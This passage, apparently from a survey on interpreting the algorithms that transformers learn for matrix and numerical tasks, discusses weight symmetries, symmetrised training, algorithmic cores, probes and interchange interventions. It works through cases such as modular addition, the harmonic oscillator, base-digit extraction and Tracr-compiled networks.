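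Li and Altafini also added a large rank-one matrix to the last layer's weights, which gave the layer a new, clearly dominant eigenvector. The tokens then aligned with it almost perfectly. This is a practical way to steer a network's output, but the result is weak evidence about what the original layers do, because their largest eigenvalues are usually close together.

Weights can also store an eigenvector computed during training. *Attention-based PCA* (Maulen-Soto and Boyer, 2026) studies a softmax attention layer whose scores all depend on one learned vector $\mu$. The layer is trained to reconstruct each token as a weighted average of the tokens in the input. If the tokens come from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed covariance matrix and the input is infinitely long, training drives $\mu$ to a multiple of that matrix's leading eigenvector from almost any starting point. If the covariance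 matrix later changes, $\mu$ still points in the old direction, whereas the looped network of Wu and colleagues computes a new eigenvector for each input.

### Accurate predictions without a known procedure

Researchers have measured the accuracy of many networks for matrix problems without identifying the algorithms they use. In *An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix*, Trojanowski and Wojtylak (2026) trained one such network on matrices that have, or nearly have, too few independent eigenvectors to form a basis. The Jordan form describes these matrices using blocks with a single eigenvalue repeated along the diagonal and 1s just above it. The network was trained to estimate the size of the largest block.

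In exact arithmetic, ranks give the answer. If zero is the only eigenvalue of $A$, the number of blocks of size at least $k$ is

$$\operatorname{rank}(A^{k-1})-\operatorname{rank}(A^k)$$

A single block of size three, for example, has powers of rank 3, 2, 1 and 0, starting with $A^0=I$. The three successive differences are all 1, so there is one block of size three. Rounding errors make this procedure unreliable, since even a tiny error can turn a zero into a non-zero number and raise the rank.

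Trojanowski and Wojtylak therefore compute the powers $A,A^2,\dots,A^d$ in advance and give them to the network as a sequence. An encoder compresses each power to 32 numbers, a two-layer transformer processes the sequence, and a classifier predicts the block size. During training, they perturb most matrices by random amounts of up to 0.1. They report that the network achieves high accuracy on such matrices, outperforms a classical numerical method, and also works on several kinds of matrix that were absent from training.

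They take this as a sign that the network captures structural properties of the matrices. The input makes the rank formula an obvious candidate for the network's procedure, perhaps with a learned threshold for treating small numbers as zero. But the network could also rely on how quickly the entries of successive powers shrink, without estimating any rank. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by testing the network on matrices whose powers shrink at the same rate but have different ranks.

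## Many weight settings for one algorithm

A trained network can follow a simple update rule even when its weights look like noise. The same steps can run in many internal coordinate systems, and ordinary training rarely favours the one that makes the formula easy to read. Comparing two networks' weights entry by entry will therefore not show whether they run the same algorithm.

### Equivalent linear systems

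Control theory has an exact account of this freedom for linear systems. Such a system keeps a state $x_k$, updates it with an input $u_k$ and reads off an output:

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k$$

If we store $Tx_k$ instead of $x_k$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix, the system becomes $(TAT^{-1},\,TB,\,CT^{-1})$. It gives the same outputs for every input, because each $T^{-1}$ cancels a $T$.

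Gradient descent on a least-squares problem is a system of this kind. Its state is $w_k$, its matrix is $A=I-\eta S$, it adds $\eta X^\top y$ at every step, and its output is the prediction $x_q^\top w_k$. With $\eta=0.5$, $X^\top y=(2,2)^\top$, $x_q=(1,1)^\top$ and a diagonal $S$ with entries 1 and 0.4, the system has a constant input of 1 and the matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

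Choosing $T=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ turns them into

$$TAT^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad TB=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad CT^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from zero, the first system passes through the states $(1,1)$, $(1.5,1.8)$ and $(1.75,2.44)$, and the second through $(2,1)$, $(3.3,1.8)$ and $(4.19,2.44)$. Both predict 2, 3.3 and 4.19 as they approach the correct answer, 7.

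The second system is the same method as the first, although it looks different because one coordinate feeds the other and the readout ignores the second coordinate. We can see this by comparing quantities that do not depend on $T$. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.5 and 0.8 in both systems. The products $CB$, $CAB$ and $CA^2B$, which give the response to a single pulse of input, are 2, 1.3 and 0.89 in both.

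Schiffman (2026) explains in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that systems of different sizes can also be equivalent. For example, adding a third coordinate that is multiplied by 0.3 at each step and that $C$ ignores gives $A$ a third eigenvalue but doesn't change the output. The Kalman decomposition, a standard tool of control theory, separates out the parts of the state that inputs cannot affect or that do not affect the output. Removing them leaves the minimal realisation, which is unique up to the choice of $T$. Comparing systems by their eigenvalues is therefore reliable only after these parts have been removed.

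### The same freedom in a transformer

An attention head computes its scores from $ZW_Q$ and $ZW_K$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QM$ and $W_K$ with $W_KM^{-\top}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the product $W_QW_K^\top$ and therefore the scores unchanged. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way without affecting the head's output. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that, for almost all weights of a single softmax attention layer, these changes and reordering the heads are the only weight changes that preserve the layer's function.

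The theorem assumes that no two heads have the same query–key product. Without that assumption, even the number of heads is not fixed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that one head can be split into two that have the same scores and contribute shares $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ of the original output.

Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, allows less freedom. It inserts a rotation between queries and keys that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so $M$ must commute with all these rotations. According to Tran and colleagues, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096 in the query and key matrices of a head with 64 dimensions. The restriction does not apply to the value and output matrices.

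Comparing the two products instead of the four separate matrices removes this ambiguity, and the extraction of EAGLE relied on this comparison. Softmax also removes the scaling freedom of linear attention, since doubling the scores changes the relative attention weights.

The algorithm is harder to identify when the network stores its iterates in coordinates that change from layer to layer. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris et al., 2026) gives the example of a transformer that runs gradient descent in a basis that rotates at every layer. Its predictions would be correct, but its activations would look disordered. If the solver's state is $Z_\ell$ and the network stores $\hat Z_\ell=Z_\ell R_\ell$, with an invertible $R_\ell$ for each layer, then the weight products of different layers are in different coordinates.

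The residual connection makes such a rotation expensive, because it passes on the old state in the old coordinates. On top of the solver's own correction, each layer would have to add

$$\hat Z_\ell\,(R_\ell^{-1}R_{\ell+1}-I)$$

which softmax attention can generally only approximate. For similar reasons, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses only the exact symmetries of attention in its main tests and leaves out those that involve normalisation or residual paths.

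Different weights can also compute exactly the same function. If a network's overall function treats all features and all classes alike but its weights do not, renaming the features and classes in the same way in every layer gives a different set of weights with the same function. With seven features and three classes, there can be up to $5{,}040\times6=30{,}240$ such sets.

### Why the permutations must be random

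Lutz and colleagues encountered this problem in a classification task with those dimensions. Each task instance has three hidden unit vectors, one per class, and a point belongs to the class whose vector has the largest inner product with it. The network receives 64 random points with one-hot label vectors, and a query whose label entries are all zero. Each layer is a single softmax attention head, without feedforward networks or normalisation. Networks with one, two and five layers were competitive with standard linear classifiers, and accuracy improved with depth, but the trained weight products had little visible structure.

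Renaming the features or the classes does not change the problem. Lutz and colleagues therefore retrained the network with a random permutation inside every layer:

$$Z_{\ell+1}=Z_\ell+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top$$

$P_\ell$ reorders the feature coordinates and the label coordinates separately. Attention operates on the reordered data, and $P_\ell^\top$ restores the original order before the layer adds its correction.

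A fixed permutation would achieve nothing. Writing $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_{VP}=W_VW_P$, the layer with a fixed $P$ computes exactly what an ordinary layer computes with the products

$$PW_{QK}P^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad PW_{VP}P^\top$$

Training could therefore absorb $P$ into the weights and arrive at the same disordered network with its rows and columns renamed.

During training, however, Lutz and colleagues drew a new permutation for every layer and every problem. The effective products then change from one forward pass to the next unless $W=PWP^\top$ for all permutations. Swapping two coordinates, for example, gives

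$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}d&c\\b&a\end{pmatrix}$$

and the two matrices are equal only if $a=d$ and $b=c$. For seven features and three labels, a $10\times10$ product that no permutation changes has only six free numbers: a diagonal and an off-diagonal value for the feature block, the same for the label block, and one constant for each of the two blocks that connect features with labels. The trained products came close enough to this form that Lutz and colleagues could leave out the permutations after training.

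The products they found were simpler still. In every layer, both had approximately the form

$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}\alpha I&0\\0&\gamma\left(I-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)\end{pmatrix}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Much of this regularity comes from the method, which pushes any network towards the six-number form. The zeros do not, since the permutations would also have allowed non-zero constants in their place. They fit another symmetry of the task that Lutz and colleagues did not enforce: flipping the sign of one feature in every point and every hidden direction leaves all the labels unchanged.

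The constant $-1/K$ can also vary. The label entries sum to the same value for every training point, so a different constant would add the same amount to all scores in a row and to all class outputs, neither of which changes the softmax result. Training that starts from small weights has almost no gradient for changing this constant, which would explain why the rows of the label block still sum to roughly zero at the end.

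### The recursion for classification

Inserting these products into the attention formula gives an explicit update rule. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features and labels of the training points, and let $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ also include the query. The superscript $c$ means that each label vector has had its mean subtracted. Each layer then computes

$$G=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\tilde XX^\top+\gamma\tilde Y^c(Y^c)^\top\right)$$

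$$\tilde X\leftarrow\tilde X+\alpha' GX,\qquad \tilde Y\leftarrow\tilde Y+\gamma' GY^c$$

with its own values of $\alpha,\gamma,\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$. The scores combine the similarity of features with the agreement of labels, and the same weights $G$ then update both.

In a small example with one feature and two classes, the training points are 2 with label $(1,0)$ and $-2$ with label $(0,1)$, and the query is 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the query's scores with the two points are 1 and $-1$, since its empty label contributes nothing, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With $\alpha'=0.1$ and $\gamma'=1$, the query moves from 1 to 1.15 and its label entries become $0.38$ and $-0.38$. From the second layer on, these entries raise the first point's score further, so an initial preference for one class grows stronger.

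Lutz and colleagues compare this process with mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves points towards a weighted average of their neighbours. In this process, the neighbours also depend on the labels. Fitting a classifier by gradient descent would instead leave the points fixed and adjust a separate set of parameters.

They also prove that the recursion can classify correctly. If its coefficients are positive and constant, and label agreement dominates the scores, the query's margin grows by a factor of at least $1+\alpha'$ per layer. But the proof assumes that any two points of the correct class are more similar to each other than to any point of another class. This almost never holds for 64 random points, some of them close to a class boundary, so the theorem does not explain the trained network's accuracy on the task it was trained for.

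Predictions about other tasks are a better test. The recursion moves unlabelled points by feature similarity, so adding more of them should help locate the classes. When Lutz and colleagues trained a network on problems with eight labelled points and more distinct classes, its accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as they added up to 120 unlabelled points. The improvement disappeared when they replaced the unlabelled points with random noise.

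The same weight pattern appeared after training with 30% wrong labels and on a task where each class is the region closest to one of several centres. This recurrence is weaker evidence, because the permutations favour the pattern in every task. When Lutz and colleagues ran the recursion as a program on two interleaved spirals, no setting they tried separated the spirals reliably.

### Is the symmetric network still the original?

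All these formulas come from a network that Lutz and colleagues trained under a constraint. The original network might use a different procedure, perhaps one that depends on treating some coordinates differently from others. To address this, they compared the two kinds of network on three fingerprints:

- the probability that the network assigns to the correct class;
- the derivatives of the class outputs with respect to the query, which describe the decision rule near that point;
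- the size of the derivatives with respect to each training point, which shows the examples that influence the answer most.

A symmetric network resembled an original about as closely as two originals resembled each other on the same problem. Rank correlations were above 0.95 for the query derivatives and about 0.8 for the influence of the examples, but nearly zero when the networks were given different problems. The two kinds of network also had almost the same accuracy when the number of layers, examples or features changed.

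Averaged over five training runs of each kind, the probabilities for the correct class agreed with $R^2$ above 0.98 on 10,000 problems. Comparing single networks would give a lower figure, because averaging reduces the differences between runs. For example, if each run's own deviations had 5% of the variance of the part that all runs share, two single runs would agree with $R^2\approx0.91$ and two averages of five runs with $R^2\approx0.98$. The explicit recursion with two numbers per weight product agreed less closely with the original networks (about 0.90) than did the symmetric network it came from (about 0.96).

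The three fingerprints are good evidence that the two kinds of network compute nearly the same function, but much weaker evidence that they share an algorithm. Lutz and colleagues claim a shared algorithm when they write that symmetrisation "changes the parameterization, not the learned algorithm". All three fingerprints depend only on how the outputs respond to the inputs. Two different solvers that both converge would also have matching fingerprints, because functions that agree everywhere have the same derivatives.

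The theorem cited by Tran and colleagues implies that a layer's function almost always fixes its two weight products. An original layer with irregular products and a symmetric layer with regular ones therefore compute different functions, on at least some inputs. Several layers together may still produce the same result, for example if one layer rotates the coordinates and a later one rotates them back. To show that this happens, a researcher would need to find a simple map between the two networks' states at each depth and check that the symmetric network's later layers can continue from the original's translated state.

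Lutz and colleagues found the algorithm RAPID using random rotations in place of permutations. The rotations remained part of the network they analysed, so the question of faithfulness to an original does not arise in the same way.

### What independently trained networks share

Schiffman leaves training unchanged and looks for what several independently trained networks have in common. His method, based on the idea of a minimal realisation, keeps only the directions in a layer's activations that both vary with the input and affect the output.

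The method collects the activations at one layer in a matrix $H$, with one row per input, and the derivatives of the outputs with respect to these activations in a matrix $J$. A singular value decomposition of $HJ^\top$ then ranks directions by a combination of how much the activations vary along them and how much they affect the outputs. The leading directions span what Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. With $P$ now standing for the projection onto the core, the core is sufficient if the network still performs the task when $Ph$ replaces the activation vector $h$, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when $h-Ph$ replaces it. Schiffman notes that a core can pass both tests even if some of its dimensions are unnecessary or the rest of the activations contain information about the task.

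The first experiment used three one-layer transformers trained to predict the next state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain had four states arranged in a circle. At each step, it stayed in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moved to the next one around the circle. All three networks reached an accuracy of 0.748, close to the best possible 0.75, although their weights were almost unrelated.

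Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 0.748, while removing it lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.26, about chance. In a larger set of twelve networks, removing three random dimensions had no effect.

The cores lay at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to each other, which is typical of unrelated subspaces in 64 dimensions. But a linear change of coordinates aligned them closely, with correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96 in the three dimensions. The third correlation is more informative than the first two, because random subspaces in the control experiment reached only 0.16 in that dimension, compared with 0.89 and 0.65 in the first two.

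Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts the core's state at each position from its state at the previous one. The matrix's eigenvalues matched those of the chain, $0.75\pm0.25i$ and $0.5$, to within about 0.02 in all three networks. The comparison uses eigenvalues because, as in the two-by-two example, they do not depend on the coordinates. But the match does not show that the network applies the chain's transition matrix. If the core only encoded the current state, the fitted matrix would have the same eigenvalues, because the inputs themselves follow the chain. High accuracy would not show it either, because a network can reach the best possible accuracy by repeating the current state.

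Modular addition allows a wider range of solutions. Three two-layer transformers learned to add numbers modulo 53, where sums wrap around to zero at 53. Their test accuracy stayed near chance long after they memorised the training examples, then rose abruptly around epoch 800, a delay known as grokking. Compact cores that passed both tests appeared at the same time. Schiffman averaged the core's activations for each answer and fitted a matrix that moves the average for $c$ to the average for $c+1$. After grokking, the matrix's eigenvalues lay on the unit circle, so it performs rotations.

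Rotations can perform addition because their angles add. If the network represents $c$ by the angle $360^\circ\cdot kc/53$, adding 1 turns the angle by a fixed amount, about 34 degrees for $k=5$. Any whole number $k$ from 1 to 26 works, and one is enough, but each of the three networks used several, in different combinations. Their matrices have different eigenvalues, so no change of coordinates can turn one into another. The networks share an algorithm only if its description leaves the choice of $k$ open.

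The size of a core can also change during training. When training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. About the same number of dimensions was still enough to perform the task, but far more had to be removed to destroy performance. Without weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

Schiffman's explanation is that weight decay favours spreading the signal over many rotations. If four equally useful rotations each supply a quarter of the required signal, the sum of their squared amplitudes is a quarter of what a single rotation would need. The fitted matrices eventually approached all 26 rotations, but this count is weak evidence when the core has about 50 dimensions. For almost any arrangement of 53 averages in 52 dimensions, some matrix moves each average exactly to the next, and that matrix contains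 all 26 rotations. The removal tests support the explanation better because they show directly that the network had stored redundant copies of the information it needed.

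## Testing whether the network uses the quantities an algorithm needs

Networks with unrelated weights may have to compute the same intermediate quantities to reach an answer. Researchers can look for these quantities even when they cannot simplify a network's weights. They can use probes to find a quantity in the activations and interventions to test whether the network uses it.

### Probes and interventions on a small example

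Suppose a network learns rules of the form $y=wx$. It receives one solved example $(x_1,y_1)$ and has to predict $y_2$ for a new input $x_2$. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark point out in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) that it can do this in at least two ways. It can compute $w=y_1/x_1$ and multiply by $x_2$, or compute the ratio $r=x_2/x_1$ and multiply by $y_1$. With $x_1=2$, $y_1=6$ and $x_2=5$, the intermediate values are $w=3$ and $r=2.5$, and both methods give 15.

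Imagine that the first layer writes two numbers, $h=(w+r,\;w-r)=(5.5,\;0.5)$, and that later layers can use them together with the original inputs. To train a linear probe for $w$, a researcher runs the network on many problems, records $h$ each time and fits the coefficients of

$$\hat w=a_1h_1+a_2h_2+b$$

by least squares, leaving the network's weights alone. The usual score on new problems is

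$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(w-\hat w)^2}{\sum(w-\bar w)^2}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Here the fit gives $a_1=a_2=\tfrac12$ and $R^2=1$. But a probe for $r$, with coefficients $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, scores just as well, so probing can't show which of the two quantities the network goes on to use.

A probe may also score highly for reasons that have little to do with the network. If $x_1$ always lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and $w$ averages zero, the guess $y_1/2$ explains more than 99% of the variance in $w$, so any network that copies $y_1$ passes the test. Researchers can detect this problem by fitting the same probe to the raw inputs or to an untrained network. They can check the probe itself with a control task, in which they assign a random number to each distinct input and train the same kind of probe to predict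 these numbers. If it predicts them nearly as well as it predicts $w$, the probe is flexible enough to learn the mapping on its own.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a second problem, the donor, and copies some of the activations from that run into the run on the first problem, where the remaining layers finish the computation. If the donor has $x_1=4$, $y_1=4$ and $x_2=6$, then $w=1$, $r=1.5$ and $h=(2.5,\,-0.5)$. Copying both components of $h$ changes the output whichever method the network uses, so the change shows only that later layers use something in $h$.

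An interchange intervention copies only the part of the activations that represents one quantity. If $P$ is the projection onto the direction for that quantity, the new activations are

$$h'=h+P\,(h_{\text{donor}}-h)$$

The direction for $w$ is $(1,1)$, which gives $h'=(3.5,\,-1.5)$. These activations represent the donor's $w=1$ and the original $r=2.5$. The table lists the outputs each method predicts.

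| Copied from the donor | Output if the network uses $w$ | Output if it uses $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 15 |
| Both activations | 5 | 9 |
| Only $w$ | 5 | 15 |
| Only $r$ | 15 | 9 |

The exchange is easy in this example because the directions for $w$ and $r$ are perpendicular. If the layer wrote $h=(w+r,\,r)$ instead, a probe would recover $w$ as $h_1-h_2$, but changing $w$ would move only $h_1$. Intervening along the probe's direction, $(1,-1)$, would then change $r$ as well. Researchers therefore have to find out how the activations change with a quantity, as well as how to read the quantity from the activations.

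### Probing for the weight vector in regression

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, searched a transformer trained on linear regression for two intermediate quantities, the moment vector $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weight vector $w$. The first step of gradient descent from zero is proportional to $X^\top y$.

Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, quantity and number of examples. Each probe learned a fixed weighting of the token positions, used it to average the activations, and passed the result through either a linear map or a small neural network. On four-dimensional problems, the probes could decode $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and $w$ from around layer 12. This order fits the two solvers the team had built by hand, one that uses gradient descent and one that updates a closed-form solution one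 example at a time.

The small neural network recovered both quantities better than the linear map did, so the activations encode them nonlinearly. The hand-built solvers store them explicitly, but this difference is not evidence against gradient descent in general, because the gradient-descent layer of von Oswald and colleagues never stores $w$ either. In the two-example network from the first section, the first layer reaches $w=1.5$ and leaves the query token with the input 4 and the entry $-6$. Recovering $w$ from that token requires dividing 6 by 4, and no linear probe can do this division for all queries. A linear probe can therefore fail on a network that runs gradient descent exactly.

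As a control, the team trained another transformer on problems in which every entry of $w$ was 1, then probed it on problems with varying $w$. The probes made much larger errors, so the inputs and the probes' flexibility alone cannot explain their success on the original network. However, the control network could solve its training task by adding up the entries of the query, so it did not need to keep information about the examples. The comparison therefore shows that the original network processed the examples, but it does not identify the procedure the network used.

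Even proof that the network uses both $X^\top y$ and $w$ would not identify the solver, because every solver that converges arrives at $w$, and gradient descent, Newton–Schulz iteration and the closed-form solution all use $X^\top y$. Finding an approximate inverse would distinguish them better. The closed-form construction stores an approximate inverse in each token, which takes 64 numbers for an eight-dimensional problem, but trained networks came close to ridge regression with only 16 activations per token. Those networks cannot have stored a full inverse in a single token, but they could have spread its products with the data over several tokens, as the construction of Fu and colleagues does.

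Akyürek and colleagues also compared the outputs of networks of different sizes. The outputs of one-layer networks best matched a single gradient step, but the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved like ridge regression, and those with eight or more behaved like least squares. The team called its probing evidence preliminary, and its probing experiments did not include interventions.

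### Candidate methods for the harmonic oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues combined probes with interventions. They proposed four criteria for concluding that a network uses a method with a particular intermediate:

- A probe can recover the intermediate from the activations.
- The network predicts better when its activations encode the intermediate better.
- The intermediate explains most of the variance of some layer's activations.
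- Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

They regard the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. To check the third, they trained a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the intermediate quantity.

They first applied the criteria to 25 small transformers trained on $y=wx$, with one to five layers and between 2 and 32 activations per token. Larger networks mostly encoded $w$ linearly, while smaller ones often did not encode it at all. They then replaced each network's activations with those the reverse probe predicted for $w=0.5$. If the network uses $w$, its output should become $0.5x$ on every problem. This worked in four networks, partly worked in five and failed in sixteen. Where the activations encoded $w^2$, the outputs corresponded to both $w=0.5$ and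 $w=-0.5$. The failures are hard to interpret, because a network may use another method or the reverse probe may produce activations too unlike the real ones.

The main experiment concerns the harmonic oscillator, a standard model of a mass on a spring. With position $x$, velocity $v$, natural frequency $\omega_0$ and damping $\gamma$, its motion follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\v\end{pmatrix}=A\begin{pmatrix}x\\v\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-\omega_0^2&-2\gamma\end{pmatrix}$$

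The network receives positions and velocities at equal time steps $\Delta t$ and predicts the next pair. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three ways it could do this. A linear multistep method combines several earlier states and their derivatives, using $A\Delta t$ as an intermediate quantity. A Taylor expansion sums higher derivatives at the latest state, using powers $(A\Delta t)^j$. The third method multiplies the latest state by the matrix exponential $e^{A\Delta t}$, which gives the next state exactly.

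The table gives results for 25 networks trained on the undamped oscillator, with results for the damped oscillator in brackets. Each probe score and share of variance is the highest among the networks.

| Intermediate | Probe $R^2$ | Correlation with accuracy | Variance explained | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A\Delta t$ | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.42 (0.15) | 11 of 25 |
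| $(A\Delta t)^3$ | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.53 (0.11) | 11 of 25 |
| $e^{A\Delta t}$ | 0.84 (0.54) | 0.89 (0.44) | 0.78 (0.16) | 18 of 25 |

To intervene, the team replaced a layer's activations with a reconstruction from one intermediate. The team counted an intervention as successful if the network still predicted better than a guess, which is a low bar. Reconstructions from $e^{A\Delta t}$ gave the lowest error, by about a factor of ten. The team then changed $\Delta t$ in the reconstruction to see whether the network would continue the motion with the new time step. Reconstructions from $e^{A\Delta t}$ again worked best, and changing $\omega_0$ gave similar results.

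All three intermediates score fairly well because they are closely related. Without damping, and with $\theta=\omega_0\Delta t$,

$$(A\Delta t)^3=-\theta^2A\Delta t,\qquad e^{A\Delta t}=\cos\theta\,I+\frac{\sin\theta}{\theta}\,A\Delta t$$

so activations that encode one of them contain information about the others. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed this by generating artificial activations from $e^{A\Delta t}$ alone. The other two intermediates then received probe scores and shares of variance close to those in the real networks. The approximate methods are also too inaccurate for much of the training data, where the average time step is half a period. Starting from $x=1$ and $v=0$ with $\omega_0=1$, the exact state half a period later is $(-1,0)$. A third-order Taylor expansion gives $(-3.93,\,2.03)$.

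The name "matrix exponential method" suggests more than the experiments establish. The network receives neither $A$ nor $\Delta t$, and $e^{A\Delta t}$ is simply the matrix that turns one state into the next. A network could estimate this matrix by regression on earlier pairs of states, without computing an exponential. The three candidates also leave out another exact rule for undamped motion:

$$x_{n+1}=2\cos\theta\;x_n-x_{n-1}$$

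The same rule holds for $v$. Besides the last two states, it requires only $\cos\theta$, which is on the diagonal of $e^{A\Delta t}$, so a probe for the matrix would partly succeed on a network that used this rule. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may operate alongside the matrix exponential.

With damping, the three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. The team suggests the network may use a method they did not consider. The damped experiments also used shorter time steps, which make approximate methods more accurate. Damped motion dies away, so late predictions need little precision. All the networks had a single attention head and no normalisation, and the data contained no noise.

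### Base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task in which the formula clearly suggests what to look for. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, the network has to return one digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y=\left\lfloor\frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor\bmod B$$

For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the formula gives $B^D=16$ and then $255/16\approx15.94$, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, which is the answer. An algorithm that follows the formula would compute $B^D$, the quotient and the rounded quotient before the answer.

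Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of $N$ and $B$ not seen in training, the networks got 99.83% of the answers right. Linear probes found all the intermediates, most clearly at the token that holds $D$. The probes recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 at layer 0 and both quotients with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at layer 2. They recovered the answer best at an output position in layer 9, the last layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. The intermediates therefore seemed to appear in the order the formula uses them.

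Darade and Thorat compared these scores with two baselines. Linear regression directly on $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave an $R^2$ of only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients, so the quantities were easier to decode from the activations than from the inputs. But networks with random weights also contained much of this information, in some cases nearly as much as the trained ones.

The design of the probing data helps explain the result for untrained networks. The examples cover at most ten bases, so there are fewer than 60 combinations of $B$ and $D$, and each recurs with many values of $N$. A linear probe on 384 activations could learn a separate value of $B^D$ for each combination, even if the network has not computed any powers. A control task that assigns a random number to each combination would show how much of the score comes from such memorization.

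Darade and Thorat used interventions to test whether the output positions use what the probes found. They first prevented these positions from attending to the $D$ token in selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect (99.75% accuracy), but accuracy was 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked and 35% with layers 1 to 9 blocked. The output therefore depends heavily on information from the $D$ token in the early layers. Since the quotients are already readable at that stage, this experiment does not show which information the output positions receive.

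To find out, Darade and Thorat patched the attention keys and values that the output positions receive from the $D$ token, replacing them with those from a donor problem that differed from the original in only one of the three inputs. A token's key determines its attention scores, and its value supplies the content. The researchers patched both in every layer and left the rest of the computation unchanged.

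Suppose the original problem is again $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, and the donor has $N=100$, so its quotient is 6.25 and its answer is 6. If the output positions obtained the quotient from the $D$ token, the patched network should output 6 instead of 15. In the experiment, donors with a different $N$ or a different $B$ never changed the answer, while donors with a different $D$ switched it to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore use this token to determine which digit to return, but they do not use the quotient that a probe can read there.

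The network might still combine $N$ and $B$ elsewhere before passing the result to the output. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that preserved most of the network's performance. The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the candidate connections and achieved 93.4% accuracy. In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions by mostly separate routes.

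The experiments show only that the $D$ token does not pass the intermediates readable there on to the output positions. They did not cover how the output positions combine the three inputs, so they do not rule out that the networks carry out the formula. Those positions may compute a quotient themselves. Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quantities might exist because every token passes through the same weights, so a computation that is useful at the output may also run at other tokens.

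Probes are more informative when a quantity is not readable from the input. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to compute whether the number of 1s among three neighbouring bits is odd, which no linear function of the bits can do. The result was unreadable at the input and after the first layer, but almost perfectly readable after the second. Gray claims to have identified the function the network computes, but not a unique circuit for it.

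### Checking the tests on networks with a known algorithm

Nobody knows in advance which intermediate quantities a test should find in a trained network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language in which operations on individual tokens correspond to feedforward layers, and operations that select tokens and average over them correspond to attention heads. The compiler gives every variable its own set of directions in the activations, assigns the operations to layers and fills in the weight matrices.

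One of their programs computes, for each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input "xacx", a feedforward layer computes a variable that marks each x, with values 1, 0, 0 and 1. An attention head then averages these values over the letters up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

A probe can mislead even in this small network. A linear probe finds the marker variable before the feedforward layer has computed it, because the input has a separate coordinate for the letter x. Interventions after the feedforward layer show that the network then uses the marker rather than the input coordinate. Changing the marker at the letter a from 0 to 1 raises the last fraction to 3/4, while changing the input coordinate has no effect. Lindner and colleagues proposed using compiled networks to test probes and causal methods, but left such tests to future work.

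Tracr is less suitable for numerical solvers because its attention heads can only compare categories, while gradient descent requires attention scores that are inner products of real-valued vectors. Researchers can instead use hand-built solvers, such as the layer constructed by von Oswald and colleagues.

Compiled networks also keep variables more separate than trained networks usually do. Trained networks often represent more variables than they have dimensions, so the variables share directions. To make compiled networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the networks' activations into fewer dimensions, training the compression to preserve the outputs and the state after each layer. The compressed networks dropped unneeded variables and represented less important ones in shared directions, which makes it harder to change one variable without affecting another.

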